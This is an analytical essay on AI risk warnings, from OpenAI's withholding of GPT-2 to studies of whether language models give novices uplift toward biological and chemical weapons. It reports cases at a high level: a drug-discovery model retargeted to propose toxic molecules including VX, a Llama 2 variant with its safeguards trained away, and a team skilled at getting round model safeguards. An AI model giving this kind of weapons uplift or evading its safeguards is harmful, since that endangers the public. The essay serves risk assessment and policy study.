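On 14 February 2019 OpenAI, then a nonprofit research group, announced GPT-2 and declined to publish the full version. OpenAI had trained GPT-2 on the text of 8 million web pages to predict the next word, and it could write several fairly coherent paragraphs on many subjects by adding one word at a time. Sceptics still cite the decision to withhold it when an AI company warns that a model is dangerous.

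### OpenAI's claims and the headlines

*Better language models and their implications* (2019) listed four misuses that OpenAI could imagine: writing misleading news, impersonating others online, filling social media with abusive or fake posts, and producing spam and phishing messages, which trick people into giving away passwords. People already did all of this by hand, but OpenAI worried that a model would let them do it cheaply and on a large scale. The company gave no date or probability for any of these harms. It also reported that GPT-2 produced reasonable text only about half the time, even on familiar subjects, and sometimes wrote about fires burning under water.

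OpenAI called its decision to withhold the full model an experiment and added, "we are not sure that it is the right decision today". A day later, *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019) took this to mean that OpenAI was not confident about the danger. But OpenAI had only expressed doubt about the decision and had not said how likely it thought the harm was. OpenAI also admitted that other researchers could reproduce GPT-2, so it hoped at most to gain time for discussion.

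The phrase "too dangerous to release" does not appear in OpenAI's announcement. It comes from headlines such as *AI text generator too dangerous to release, say creators* (Cockburn, 2019) and *Scientists have made an AI that they think is too dangerous* (Robitzski, 2019). The phrase has some basis, since OpenAI did withhold the model for fear of misuse, but it makes a hesitant decision sound firm. Cockburn quoted the announcement at length but left out the sentence in which OpenAI expressed doubt about its decision. Seven years later, The Decoder put the phrase in quotation marks and attributed it to OpenAI.

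Many machine-learning researchers thought OpenAI was seeking publicity, and complained that they could not check the work without access to it. People who worked on AI policy mostly welcomed the attempt to set norms for publishing risky research, even if GPT-2 was not especially risky, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

### Nine months of staged release

In February OpenAI had promised only to discuss its strategy again after six months. In May it adopted a plan that it called staged release, under which it would publish larger and larger versions and look for misuse after each one. The size of a version is its number of parameters, the values that a model adjusts as it learns. Researchers at Cornell University asked people how credible they found the text from the three larger versions:

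| Month of release in 2019 | Parameters | Credibility score out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | No score reported |
| May | 355 million | 6.07 |
| August | 774 million | 6.72 |
| November | 1.5 billion | 6.91 |

The small gap between the last two scores made OpenAI more willing to publish the full model, because the model would add little to what anyone could already download.

By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and the chip company NVIDIA had trained a model more than five times as large. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, announced that he would publish his own copy in defiance of OpenAI, but changed his mind after talking to the company and other researchers. A group at Brown University published a similar model, partly to show that it could be done.

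*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI's own follow-up report, gives the fullest account of misuse. Solaiman and colleagues monitored online forums where people had previously organised disinformation and hate campaigns. They found some people discussing how to misuse GPT-2, but no sign that anyone was writing the software to do it. Most of those people seemed to know little about machine learning. Solaiman and colleagues thought media attention had prompted the discussions, which had declined by mid-May. If so, publicity about the danger had attracted the interest of would-be abusers.

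They concluded that threats from people with few skills or resources were less immediate than OpenAI had believed. They could not conclude the same about governments and sophisticated criminals, who do not plan on public forums, and they knew that several governments had experimented with language models. OpenAI was also judging the results of its own policy, though a company trying to vindicate its warning would have had little reason to report finding so little evidence of a threat.

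Some research supported the original concern. A centre on terrorism at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies trained copies of GPT-2 on extremist writing and found that they could produce consistent propaganda for four ideologies. This showed that misuse was possible, though not that anyone was attempting it.

### Why little harm followed

No wave of fake news followed after OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model to the public in November 2019, so withholding the model had not been what prevented one.

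The main technical defence against GPT-2 text was a detector that OpenAI published, which was only about 95% accurate at recognising text from the full model. This weakens one possible argument for the delay, that it gave other people time to prepare. If the detector makes mistakes equally often on human and machine writing, and 100 of every 10,000 posts on a website come from GPT-2, it will catch 95 of those but also flag 495 posts by people, so about five in every six flags will be wrong. OpenAI thought a usable detector would need to be at least 99.9% accurate.

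The better explanation is that GPT-2 was unreliable and hard to use. A spammer needed some programming skill to run it, and then had to read the output and throw much of it away. Solaiman and colleagues expected this to change once somebody built a simple public interface for producing text in bulk, but could not say when.

Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director in 2019, thinks that is roughly what happened. Five years later, he wrote in *Import AI 375* (Clark, 2024) that every misuse on OpenAI's list had occurred, but mostly with much better systems released far later. Abuse grew when products such as ChatGPT made the technology easy to use. Even then, the harm was smaller than he had expected. He thought the most disruptive use so far was low-grade writing produced to make money online, which OpenAI had not listed.

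Clark helped write the original warning, so he has a reason to say that its predictions came true. His admission that he misjudged their timing and severity is more persuasive because it counts against him. His assessment also stops in mid-2024, and models have since become better at influencing people. In *Import AI 414*, Clark describes an experiment in which Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet was better than people at leading others to an answer, whether right or wrong. Such an experiment cannot measure how much disinformation people produce with these models, or how many readers it fools.

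The GPT-2 warning is most fairly described as exaggerated. The danger was real, but it was further off than OpenAI thought and, at least until 2024, less severe. OpenAI's wording exaggerated it somewhat, and the headlines did so a great deal. There is no good evidence that OpenAI lied. But OpenAI deserves only part of the leniency due to a cautious forecaster, because it never said how likely it thought the harm was.

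GPT-2 did little harm because it wrote unreliably and few people could use it. Neither is true of the models companies sell now, so the episode is limited evidence about later models.

### How OpenAI came to describe its own caution

OpenAI is now among the critics of its GPT-2 decision. It wrote in *How we think about safety and alignment* (March 2025) that it had treated the model with "outsized caution" for its apparent power. It blamed an old assumption that human-level AI would arrive in one sudden leap, which would make every earlier system a rehearsal for that moment.

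Miles Brundage, a co-author of the 2019 announcement who later led OpenAI's policy research, called this a rewriting of history. *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Brundage said the belief in a sudden leap had played no part in the decision to hold back GPT-2. Clark's account supports him, because it describes a worry about gradual progress. Clark recalls that GPT-2's abilities grew steadily as OpenAI made it larger, and that he and his colleagues were worried about the successors they could already foresee.

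Brundage's larger objection was to the standard of proof the new account seemed to set. If people remember GPT-2 as needless alarm, a company can demand overwhelming evidence of imminent danger before it delays anything. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz made a similar point in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, arguing that it would be very dangerous to conclude that OpenAI had looked silly without working out exactly why the decision was a mistake.

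OpenAI's chief executive returned to the subject in April 2026, less than three weeks after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) called the fear about GPT-2 "a misplaced worry" and wrote that OpenAI had been nervous because it was not sure how the model would affect society. By his account, OpenAI was responding to uncertainty and had not forecast a disaster. A precaution against an unknown risk can be sensible even if the risk turns out to be small, just as a few harmless outcomes barely count against someone who warned of a 2% chance of harm.

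That defence works better for OpenAI's decision to delay than for the forecasts in its announcement. OpenAI predicted that the technology would make fake content cheaper and that the public would have to become more sceptical of what it read online. People may fairly judge those forecasts by what happened.

### Whether staged release was worth having

Altman credits GPT-2 with leading OpenAI to "iterative deployment", its practice of releasing systems step by step and learning from how people use them. Brundage says GPT-2's staged release was already an example of this. He is right about the method, but OpenAI announced the stages only in May, three months after withholding the model.

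For a time, other developers followed OpenAI. The Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington released their text generator, Grover, in stages, and the company Hugging Face held back some of its models. Peter Eckersley of the Partnership on AI, which OpenAI belonged to, told MIT Technology Review that the staged release had been a useful experiment.

Withholding GPT-2 also had drawbacks. Vanya Cohen, one of the Brown replicators, argued in the same article that it slowed research on countermeasures more than it slowed replication. Clark suspects that it even encouraged replication, because people wanted to prove OpenAI wrong. He estimates that a model that cost perhaps $50,000 to $100,000 to train in 2019 would have cost $250 to $500 five years later. With training costs falling that fast, no developer could have kept the technology scarce for long.

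The engineer Chip Huyen thought at the time that staged release achieved little for GPT-2, which was easy to copy, but might set a useful precedent, according to The Decoder. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) built on that precedent by proposing that a neutral board decide who gets early access to a model, so that auditors would not fear losing access if they reported unflattering results. But most developers chose to add safeguards and then release their models. When Stability AI tried a gradual release of its image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022, the model leaked within 12 days, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) by Irene Solaiman, lead author of OpenAI's follow-up report.

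### "Scare, hype, release"

Gary Marcus draws the most pointed comparison with GPT-2. When Anthropic put Mythos on general sale two months after its warning, Marcus wrote that the same people had been using the same tactic for seven years, which he summed up as scare, hype and release. He is right about the people, since three of the seven who wrote the 2019 announcement, Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Clark, went on to co-found Anthropic. This makes his argument stronger than one that holds OpenAI's mistake against an unrelated company.

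Announcing a danger, waiting and then releasing the model is weak evidence of bad faith. A developer that only wanted publicity would do this, but so would an honest developer that found a danger, spent some months testing or adding safeguards, and then judged the model safe enough. To tell them apart, a critic has to look at what changed between the announcement and the release. For GPT-2, OpenAI had monitored misuse, other groups had built similar models, and the credibility scores had levelled off. For Mythos, Anthropic had added safeguards, and a critic would need to find out whether they work.

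Two episodes are also little evidence for the charge that the same warning has been repeated for seven years. An alarmist would have raised the alarm far more often. According to The Decoder, the industry largely stopped withholding models after 2019, and Anthropic released several generations of Claude before it held one back.

### Evidence that GPT-2 changed anyone's response

People do use GPT-2 as an argument against later warnings, but it is much harder to find anyone who ignored a warning because of it. Marcus is a doubtful example. When Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026, his article *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown* relied on technical objections, such as the easier conditions in which Anthropic had tested the model. He brought up GPT-2 two months later, when he had already made up his mind.

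Other people knew the history and still took the new warning seriously. The developer Simon Willison, quoted in The Decoder, said that calling a model too dangerous to release is a great way to create excitement, but that he expected Anthropic's caution was justified. The US government also intervened despite the precedent. By June 2026 it had imposed export controls that barred Anthropic from letting foreign nationals use its models, according to Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* (2026).

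These examples cannot rule out a cry-wolf effect among the wider public, because a columnist's comparison with GPT-2 doesn't show how many readers it convinced. An experiment could test for the effect by giving two groups the same evidence about a new model, reminding only one group of GPT-2, and comparing how many people in each support restrictions.

The clearest change is in Clark, one of the people who gave the warning. He wrote in 2024 that looking back at GPT-2 had made him doubt his ability to predict when a danger would arrive or how bad it would be. He had come to oppose several policies popular with people worried about AI, including licences for developers and a worldwide pause. He still wanted governments to measure what AI systems can do, as OpenAI had recommended in 2019. He also regretted that OpenAI had not run an experiment to support its warning about each misuse. Anthropic's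 warning about Mythos did come with test results, although the company may have had other reasons for publishing them.

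## Warnings that AI could help make biological and chemical weapons, 2022 to 2025

In 2022 Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small drug company in North Carolina, warned about its own software and supported the warning with an experiment, which OpenAI had not done with GPT-2. The company's program, MegaSyn, proposes molecules that might make good medicines and normally penalises those likely to be poisonous. For a talk at a Swiss arms-control conference, the company's scientists made it reward toxicity instead. It proposed 40,000 molecules in under six hours on a computer from 2015, according to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*. They included the nerve agent VX and many new substances that the program predicted would be more toxic than VX.

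In *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (2022), Urbina, Lentzos and Invernizzi presented the result as a warning to their own field. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) reported that nobody had made any of the molecules.

The software had produced only a list of molecules with predicted toxicity scores, which is a long way from a weapon. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, told Scientific American that in past weapons programmes, theory had repeatedly proved easier than practice. She thought it premature to regulate such software before somebody had shown that it made weapons easier to develop. But the company's scientists had refused to test the molecules, or even to narrow down the list, because they already wondered whether they had crossed an ethical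 line. Warnings about weapons are hard to prove because responsible scientists will not run the experiment that would be most convincing.

The presence of VX on the list also suggests that a new molecule would add little, because terrorists can already choose from known poisons. The cult Aum Shinrikyo made one of these, sarin, and killed 14 people with it on the Tokyo subway in 1995. According to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, the attack could have killed hundreds, but the cult had not worked out how to spread the sarin. The 2022 warning was true, but the difficulty of designing toxic molecules had probably not been stopping many people from carrying out chemical attacks.

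### Warnings without a comparison group

By 2023 the worry had moved to chatbots, which need no specialist training to use. In *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?*, Soice, Rocha and colleagues (2023) report that students with no scientific background at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) spent an hour asking chatbots how someone might cause a pandemic. The chatbots named four potential pathogens and gave advice on obtaining them. The researchers concluded that language models would make pathogens capable of causing a pandemic widely accessible, even to people with little or no laboratory training, as soon as scientists had credibly identified them.

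That October, Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues (2023), in *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access*, described a similar exercise with Llama 2, a model whose weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) anyone could download. Participants asked two versions of the model how to obtain the 1918 influenza virus. One version's safeguards had been removed through training. Gopal and colleagues concluded that publishing the weights of more capable future models would spread the ability to acquire biological weapons, whatever safeguards their developers had built in.

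Neither study had a group that used only the internet, so neither could measure uplift. The Llama study does support the narrower claim that people can strip the safeguards from a model once they have its weights. That will matter for any dangerous model, even if Llama 2 was not dangerous.

The missing comparison became a serious embarrassment once others began to cite such work. *Propaganda or Science*, an online critique, checked every citation about biology in a policy paper that argued for banning powerful open models. Most led back to a single experiment without a control group. The strongest of the others were statements from Anthropic, based on data that nobody outside the company could see. A reader who counted the citations would have counted one source several times, as people did over Iraq. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) found that the earlier studies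 did not, on their own, show that open models had increased the risk, though it did not call those studies flawed.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told a US Senate subcommittee on 25 July 2023 that the company had spent six months studying the risk of AI helping to make biological weapons, working with biosecurity experts (Amodei, 2023, *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*). He said they had found that existing models could fill in some of the difficult steps in producing such a weapon, but only incompletely and unreliably. Extrapolating two to three years ahead, he saw "a substantial risk" that models would be able to fill in all the missing pieces if nobody put appropriate guardrails in place.

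Amodei's warning was better than OpenAI's about GPT-2 because it included a date, a condition and an admission of what current models could not do. But it gave no probability, and "substantial" could mean 10% or 60%. The condition was also easy to leave out in a summary. The Indianapolis Business Journal's *AI leaders warn Congress the technology could be used to create bioweapons* described his fear as AI helping to create bioweapons "in as little as two years", which kept the earlier date but omitted the condition about guardrails. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, said the danger might come even sooner, according to The Washington Times (2023).

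In October 2023, before anyone had published a test with a comparison group, President Biden ordered companies to test whether their most advanced models could help with biological and nuclear weapons and to report the results. This was a reasonable response to an alarming claim backed by weak evidence, because testing does little harm compared with either a ban or an attack.

### The first controlled tests

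The chief executive of RAND, an American research institute, had voiced concerns like Amodei's to the Senate in March 2023. That October, the RAND newsletter *Could AI Be Misused to Plan Biological Attacks?* (2023) suggested that AI might help attacks succeed where earlier ones had failed for lack of knowledge. Three months later, RAND published a much more reassuring result.

Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024), in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, had teams of researchers play attackers in four fictional scenarios. In each scenario, one team had only the internet and two teams also had an AI model. Eight experts then judged how workable the teams' plans were. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), published the same month, reported a test in which people worked alone on research tasks. All of them had the internet,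 and half also had the company's GPT-4 model.

| | Mouton and colleagues | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| People compared | 12 teams of three | 50 biologists with PhDs and 50 students |
| AI system | Two unnamed models with safeguards | GPT-4, in a version that did not refuse questions for the biologists |
| Time allowed | Seven weeks, up to 80 hours each | One session of up to five hours |
| What the experts scored | How workable the whole plan was, out of 9 | How accurate the answers were, out of 10 |
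| Difference with AI | 0.22 points lower | 0.88 points higher for biologists, 0.25 for students |

The RAND teams' plans scored an average of 3.52 without AI and 3.30 with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With so few teams, the results are consistent with AI lowering scores by as much as about 1.2 points or raising them by as much as about 0.8. But a gain of 0.8 would have raised the average only to 4.3, and a score of 4 on the scale means a plan has multiple flaws. The trial could therefore have missed a modest benefit, but it is fairly good evidence that the models of summer 2023 did not turn such teams into competent planners.

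Who was in a team mattered more than whether it had AI. Mouton and colleagues added two teams with little experience of biology or language models, and gave them AI. They came last and third from last of the 15 teams. A third added team, whose members were skilled at getting round a model's safeguards, came first with a score of 5.24, though fewer experts scored its plan. It succeeded mainly because its members read academic papers carefully, and their skill with the model contributed little.

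OpenAI's participants did somewhat better with GPT-4, but the differences were not statistically significant, and the company concluded that the model gave "at most a mild uplift". Walsh (2024) reports that critics objected to a statistical correction without which the result would have been significant. Researchers use such corrections when they measure many things at once, because one of them may well look significant by chance. The corrections also make real effects easier to miss. Scientists usually accept this, but it is harder to justify when a missed effect could help someone make a weapon that kills thousands. OpenAI acknowledged that its study could detect only very large effects and that relying on significance alone was a problem.

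Walsh thought both organisations had overstated their conclusions, since one had tested only planning and the other only finding information, and neither had asked anyone to do laboratory work. A participant who made a mistake early in one of OpenAI's tasks also got no credit for later steps, so someone who got most of a task right could score about the same as someone who knew nothing.

Even so, the reassuring result should have raised RAND's credibility, since an alarmist would not have published it. OpenAI deserves less credit because it has a commercial interest in finding its own models harmless.

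### Thin evidence and California's bill

Doubts about the evidence spread during 2024. In September, Lentzos, Littlewood and colleagues (2024) wrote that headlines gave the impression that AI was putting sophisticated biological weapons within any malicious person's reach. Filippa Lentzos had co-written the paper on toxic molecules, so not everyone who noted the gap between headlines and evidence had dismissed the danger from the start.

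The most thorough criticism, *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024), came out in December. It reviewed the published studies and found them immature, often speculative and sometimes opaque. The MIT classroom exercise had involved at most 12 students. Anthropic had reported "minor uplift" from its Claude 3 model without saying how many people took part. The same consultancy, Gryphon Scientific, had worked on both controlled tests. Most importantly, getting information is only an early step towards an attack. An attacker also needs materials, equipment and practical skill, and no study had shown that better information led to success at the later steps.

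Some of these critics worked for Cohere and Mistral, AI developers with an interest in light regulation, but others were academics. Readers could also check the critics' argument against the studies. The critics described the danger as a future risk and called it irresponsible to dismiss it altogether.

Peppin and colleagues were right that the evidence was thin, but they went slightly too far in concluding that current models did not meaningfully increase the risk of an attack. Small trials with no significant result can't establish that. They also quoted the astronomer Carl Sagan's maxim that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but the cost-loss rule can justify a low-cost precaution without such evidence.

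In 2024 the California legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the largest AI models to guard against catastrophic harms, including mass-casualty biological attacks. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, objecting in his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024) that it was not informed by "an empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and their capabilities. The bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, rejected the criticism in a California State Senate press release, saying that leading AI experts had helped to write the bill.

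It is hard to tell how much the biological studies influenced the veto, because Newsom was complaining about evidence on AI in general. He also objected that the bill regulated models by their size, regardless of how people used them. Peppin and colleagues published more than two months later, so they cannot have influenced him. Newsom did not dismiss the danger, and he agreed that California could not afford to wait for a major catastrophe before acting. His veto is therefore a poor example of a cry-wolf effect, although doubts about evidence gave him a reason to refuse this bill.

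Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) reports that Newsom announced he would work with the AI scientist Fei-Fei Li and others on the analysis he wanted. A year earlier, Amodei had offered Congress a similar analysis, extrapolating from the models of the time to those of 2025 and 2026, but legislators could not check it because the underlying data were private.

### The change in 2025

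Sceptics had argued that chatbots could provide textbook knowledge but not the practical knowledge that biologists gain in the laboratory. In 2025 researchers from several organisations, including MIT's Media Lab and the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, published the Virology Capabilities Test, which tests for this knowledge with 322 questions about practical problems in virology laboratories. Experts with internet access averaged 22.1%, according to eWeek. OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8% and did better than 94% of the experts on questions in their own specialities.

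This result seriously weakened the claim that models had only textbook knowledge. It did not prove that they could guide a beginner, who may not notice a problem or know what to ask about it. The experts' 22% average shows that the questions were very hard, and does not measure how often virologists are right at work. The test was also not fully independent of the earlier warnings, because both it and the MIT classroom exercise came from the Media Lab.

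Some researchers came to think that the need for practical skill had never been much of a barrier. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, published by RAND, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that safety assessments that assume otherwise create a false sense of security. They cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build an explosive. His case shows that a determined amateur can learn difficult techniques, but it is only suggestive because growing a virus requires different ones.

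Developers acted before this dispute was settled. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections, including filters to block help with such weapons and tighter security against theft of the model. Anthropic had not concluded that Opus 4 had reached the threshold that required these protections, but it could no longer rule this out as it had for earlier models. In June OpenAI's head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, said he expected some successors of o3 to reach the company's high-risk class, according to Fortune (2025). In July OpenAI treated its new ChatGPT agent as a high-risk model in biology, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe harm.

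OpenAI said it would be unacceptable to wait for a biological attack before deciding how strong the safeguards should be. The toxic-molecule paper had drawn attention to new substances in 2022, but Futurism quotes Heidecke as saying he was more worried about AI helping people replicate threats experts already knew well. His warning was less dramatic and more plausible, because a beginner gains far more from help with a known method than from a list of untested substances.

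### When Amodei's forecast fell due

The two to three years in Amodei's forecast ended between July 2025 and July 2026. In mid-2025, the direction of his forecast looked right. Models had gone from giving unreliable help to outscoring most virologists on a practical test, and two leading developers could no longer show that their models were safe without extra protection. But nobody had shown that a model could fill in all the missing pieces, and the research group Active Site ran a laboratory trial of beginners that summer that found no significant uplift overall.

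Evidence from computer-based tasks became stronger over the following months. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that access to language models often raised novices to expert level or above on tasks that could also serve a weapon-maker. Developers had nominally met Amodei's condition, but the models' safeguards did not meaningfully impede the novices in the study. This makes it harder to claim that guardrails prevented what he had feared.

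No AI-enabled biological attack had happened by early 2026, according to Transformer. This is very weak evidence against Amodei's forecast, which was about an ability, not an attack. Biological attacks are extremely rare. Mouton and colleagues found only 36 in 50 years, or about 0.7 a year, among more than 209,000 terrorist attacks. If biological attacks happen at random at that rate, about half of all years will pass without one. If AI doubled the rate, about a quarter still would. One year without an attack would therefore only halve the odds that AI had doubled the rate.

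Amodei appears to have been right about the trend, but he probably expected the result too early. How much this should reduce trust in him depends on what probability he meant by "substantial". If models still could not fill in all the missing pieces in July 2026, a listener who was initially 50% confident in his estimate should now be 41% confident if Amodei meant 30%, but only 9% confident if he meant 90%.

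### Can a warning of uncertainty be false?

In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI warned only that they could not rule out a danger from their models. Such a warning is a claim about the company's tests, so it is false if those tests did rule the danger out, and misleading if the company avoided an affordable test that would have done so. An outsider who sees the tests can check both. The warning does not become false if the model turns out to be harmless. Since nobody can rule out anything completely, the claim has a definite meaning only if the company says beforehand how unlikely a danger must be, or what test result it would need, before it counts the danger as ruled out.

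Even an honest statement of this kind may reflect the test more than the model. Suppose 10 of every 100 new models are dangerous, and a company uses a question-and-answer test on which every dangerous model scores highly. At first, 18 of the 90 harmless models also score highly, so a high-scoring model has a 36% chance of being dangerous. A few years later, nearly all models can answer the questions, and 81 of the 90 harmless ones score highly, so the chance falls to 11%. In both periods the company can truthfully say that it cannot rule out danger from a high-scoring model, but it now says this about 91 of every 100 models, up from 28. Warnings have more than tripled because the test has become worse at separating dangerous models from harmless ones, even though the share of dangerous models has stayed the same.

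In 2025 models were learning more biology and old tests were becoming too easy to be informative, and both probably contributed to the new warnings. A company can help people tell these causes apart by running harder tests, and by relaxing the safeguards if a model does badly on them. If it says for years that it is uncertain about every model and never runs a test that could resolve the uncertainty, people will have good reason to stop paying attention to its warnings.

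Disagreements about these warnings are mostly about who has to prove what. Peppin and colleagues expected those who claim a danger to provide strong evidence for it. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* says instead that governments and developers should either show that a model does not make dangerous biology meaningfully easier or strengthen its guardrails. Neither rule suits every precaution. A filter that sometimes refuses a legitimate biologist's question does fairly little harm and is easy to remove, so it may be justified even when the danger is uncertain. A ban on publishing model weights would deprive many researchers of useful tools, so it needs better evidence of danger. The critic of the open-model paper could consistently reject the ban and accept Anthropic's filters.

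Filters have drawbacks, however, and those of stronger filters may be greater than they seem. The same study of novices found that refusing a dangerous question was often less effective than giving a plausible but wrong answer. A developer that deliberately gave wrong answers would sometimes mislead an honest scientist, who would have no way of knowing.

The careful wording of 2025 also does more to keep a company's statements accurate than to protect its reputation. Many listeners will hear "we cannot rule out that it helps people make biological weapons" as "it helps people make biological weapons", much as newspapers turned OpenAI's hesitation over GPT-2 into a firm claim of danger. If no attack follows, they may wrongly remember that the company raised a false alarm. Developers could reduce this risk by publishing a rough probability with each decision. But finding out whether a model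 does help would require testing what beginners can do in a laboratory.

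## The laboratory trial of 2025 and how experts and governments responded

Active Site, a research nonprofit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran such a test in the summer of 2025. It recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave them eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. They attempted tasks like those involved in making a virus from its genetic sequence. Active Site randomly assigned participants to use either the internet alone or the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions.

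*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes several precautions against bias. The researchers registered their main measure in advance, and the staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them. Participants had safety training and a four-hour course on using AI, but nobody taught them any biology. They received a goal for each task and a list of supplies, some of which they did not need, and they could try as often as they liked. They had to produce a harmless virus that cannot reproduce by itself.

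The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the success rates for each task:

| Task | Internet and AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Growing cells | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus | 18% | 12% |
| All three | 5.2% | 6.6% |

None of these differences was statistically significant, though the one for growing cells came close. The AI group succeeded at that task about six days sooner than the internet group. More than half of the internet group also learned to grow cells, which surprised Hong and colleagues because biologists usually learn it from a mentor. The trial therefore only partly supported the view that the need for practical skill keeps beginners out of biology, even though AI helped less than expected.

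### What nine completions can show

The main result depends on the nine people who completed every task, four of the 77 with AI and five of the 76 without. They were probably unusually able. Participants had to grow cells before they could try to produce the virus. If success at the other two tasks had been unrelated, only 2 or 3% of each group would have completed everything. The actual shares were about two to three times as high, which suggests that the same few people tended to succeed at both. If random assignment had put two more of the nine in the AI group, that group would have had the higher completion rate.

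The trial was also less sensitive than its designers intended. They planned for completion rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the actual rates, a model that doubled the odds of finishing, from about 7% to 12%, would have produced a statistically significant result only 36% of the time, and one that tripled the odds, 73% of the time.

Given those figures, after a result of "no significant difference", someone who had thought it equally likely that AI had no effect or doubled the odds should still give the doubling a probability of about 40%. If the alternative had been a tripling, its probability should fall to about 22%. The actual counts are slightly stronger evidence against a large effect, because the AI group did worse.

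Hong and colleagues combined the results of all five tasks in the trial, including two outside the core sequence, and estimated that AI made a beginner about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI probably helped a little, but it may have made no difference or lowered the success rate, and it probably did not triple it. They did this analysis because completions turned out to be rare, so it deserves less weight than the measure they had registered in advance. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps they tracked, but these results are not independent, since anyone who reached a late step had also passed the earlier ones.

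The trial's implications for a real attacker are less clear. A real attempt would be harder in some ways, because participants did not have to set up a laboratory, obtain materials or combine the separate tasks into one project. On the other hand, they were students paid by the hour who could not ask anyone for help and had to stop after eight weeks. Many in the AI group also made poor use of the models. Two in five never uploaded a picture, although a model can often analyze a photograph of a failed experiment. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

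### Why a large surprise changed risk estimates only slightly

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, had asked 77 people to forecast the result. Thirty were superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions, 30 were biosecurity experts and 17 were virologists. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, report the median forecasts for completing all three core tasks:

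| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The forecast was far too high. If 27% of beginners with AI could have finished, about 21 of the 77 should have done so, but only four did. The virologists, who knew the work best, were the least accurate. Perhaps they had forgotten how hard it is for a beginner, but with only 17 virologists, the gap between the groups is uncertain.

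Parry and colleagues had also asked how likely it was that people would cause, by accident or on purpose, a disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. Three months later, 65 of the forecasters answered again, knowing the result of the trial. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

The forecasts changed little partly because the trial tested only one route to an outbreak, a beginner getting help from a chatbot. A laboratory accident, a state weapons programme or a trained scientist could also cause one. Suppose a forecaster's 0.3% consisted of 0.2% for those other routes and 0.1% for beginners with AI. Even if the forecaster concluded from the trial that beginners posed no danger, the estimate would fall only to 0.2%. The trial also tested models from 2025, while the question was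 about 2028. After seeing the result, the forecasters still expected the AI group's success rate to rise to 7% if the trial were repeated in 2026 and to 11% if it were repeated in 2030.

The respondents' answers to a hypothetical question suggest that they were not simply refusing to change their minds. Parry and colleagues asked them to imagine that a later trial found a fivefold uplift, with 25% of the AI group and 5% of the internet group finishing. Their median estimate of the outbreak risk rose, but it only roughly doubled, from 0.3% to 0.7%.

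The two responses are about the same size relative to the size of each surprise. If the risk rises with the square root of the uplift, a fivefold uplift would multiply the risk by 2.2, from 0.3% to 0.67%. The forecasters had expected AI to multiply the completion rate by about 2.25 (27% divided by 12%). The multiple was 0.8 in the trial's raw counts and 1.3 for the core tasks in the combined analysis. Under the same rule, that shortfall should lower the risk from 0.3% to between 0.18% and 0.23%, and the forecasters said 0.2%. This is only a rough check, because the medians for different questions may come from different people. But it is consistent with the forecasters giving about the same weight to reassuring evidence as they would have given to alarming evidence.

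The forecasters' initial estimates also differed from one another by much more than the trial changed them. At first, the middle half of their estimates for the outbreak ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. That range narrowed considerably after they saw the result and one another's forecasts.

One of the trial's authors drew a similar lesson in a post for METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models. The author thought the models of the time posed less risk than most experts had inferred from question-and-answer tests, but still advised companies to develop safeguards before a trial showed an urgent need for them, because good filters take months to build. Four new frontier models came out during the trial.

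### Wrong answers or unskilled hands

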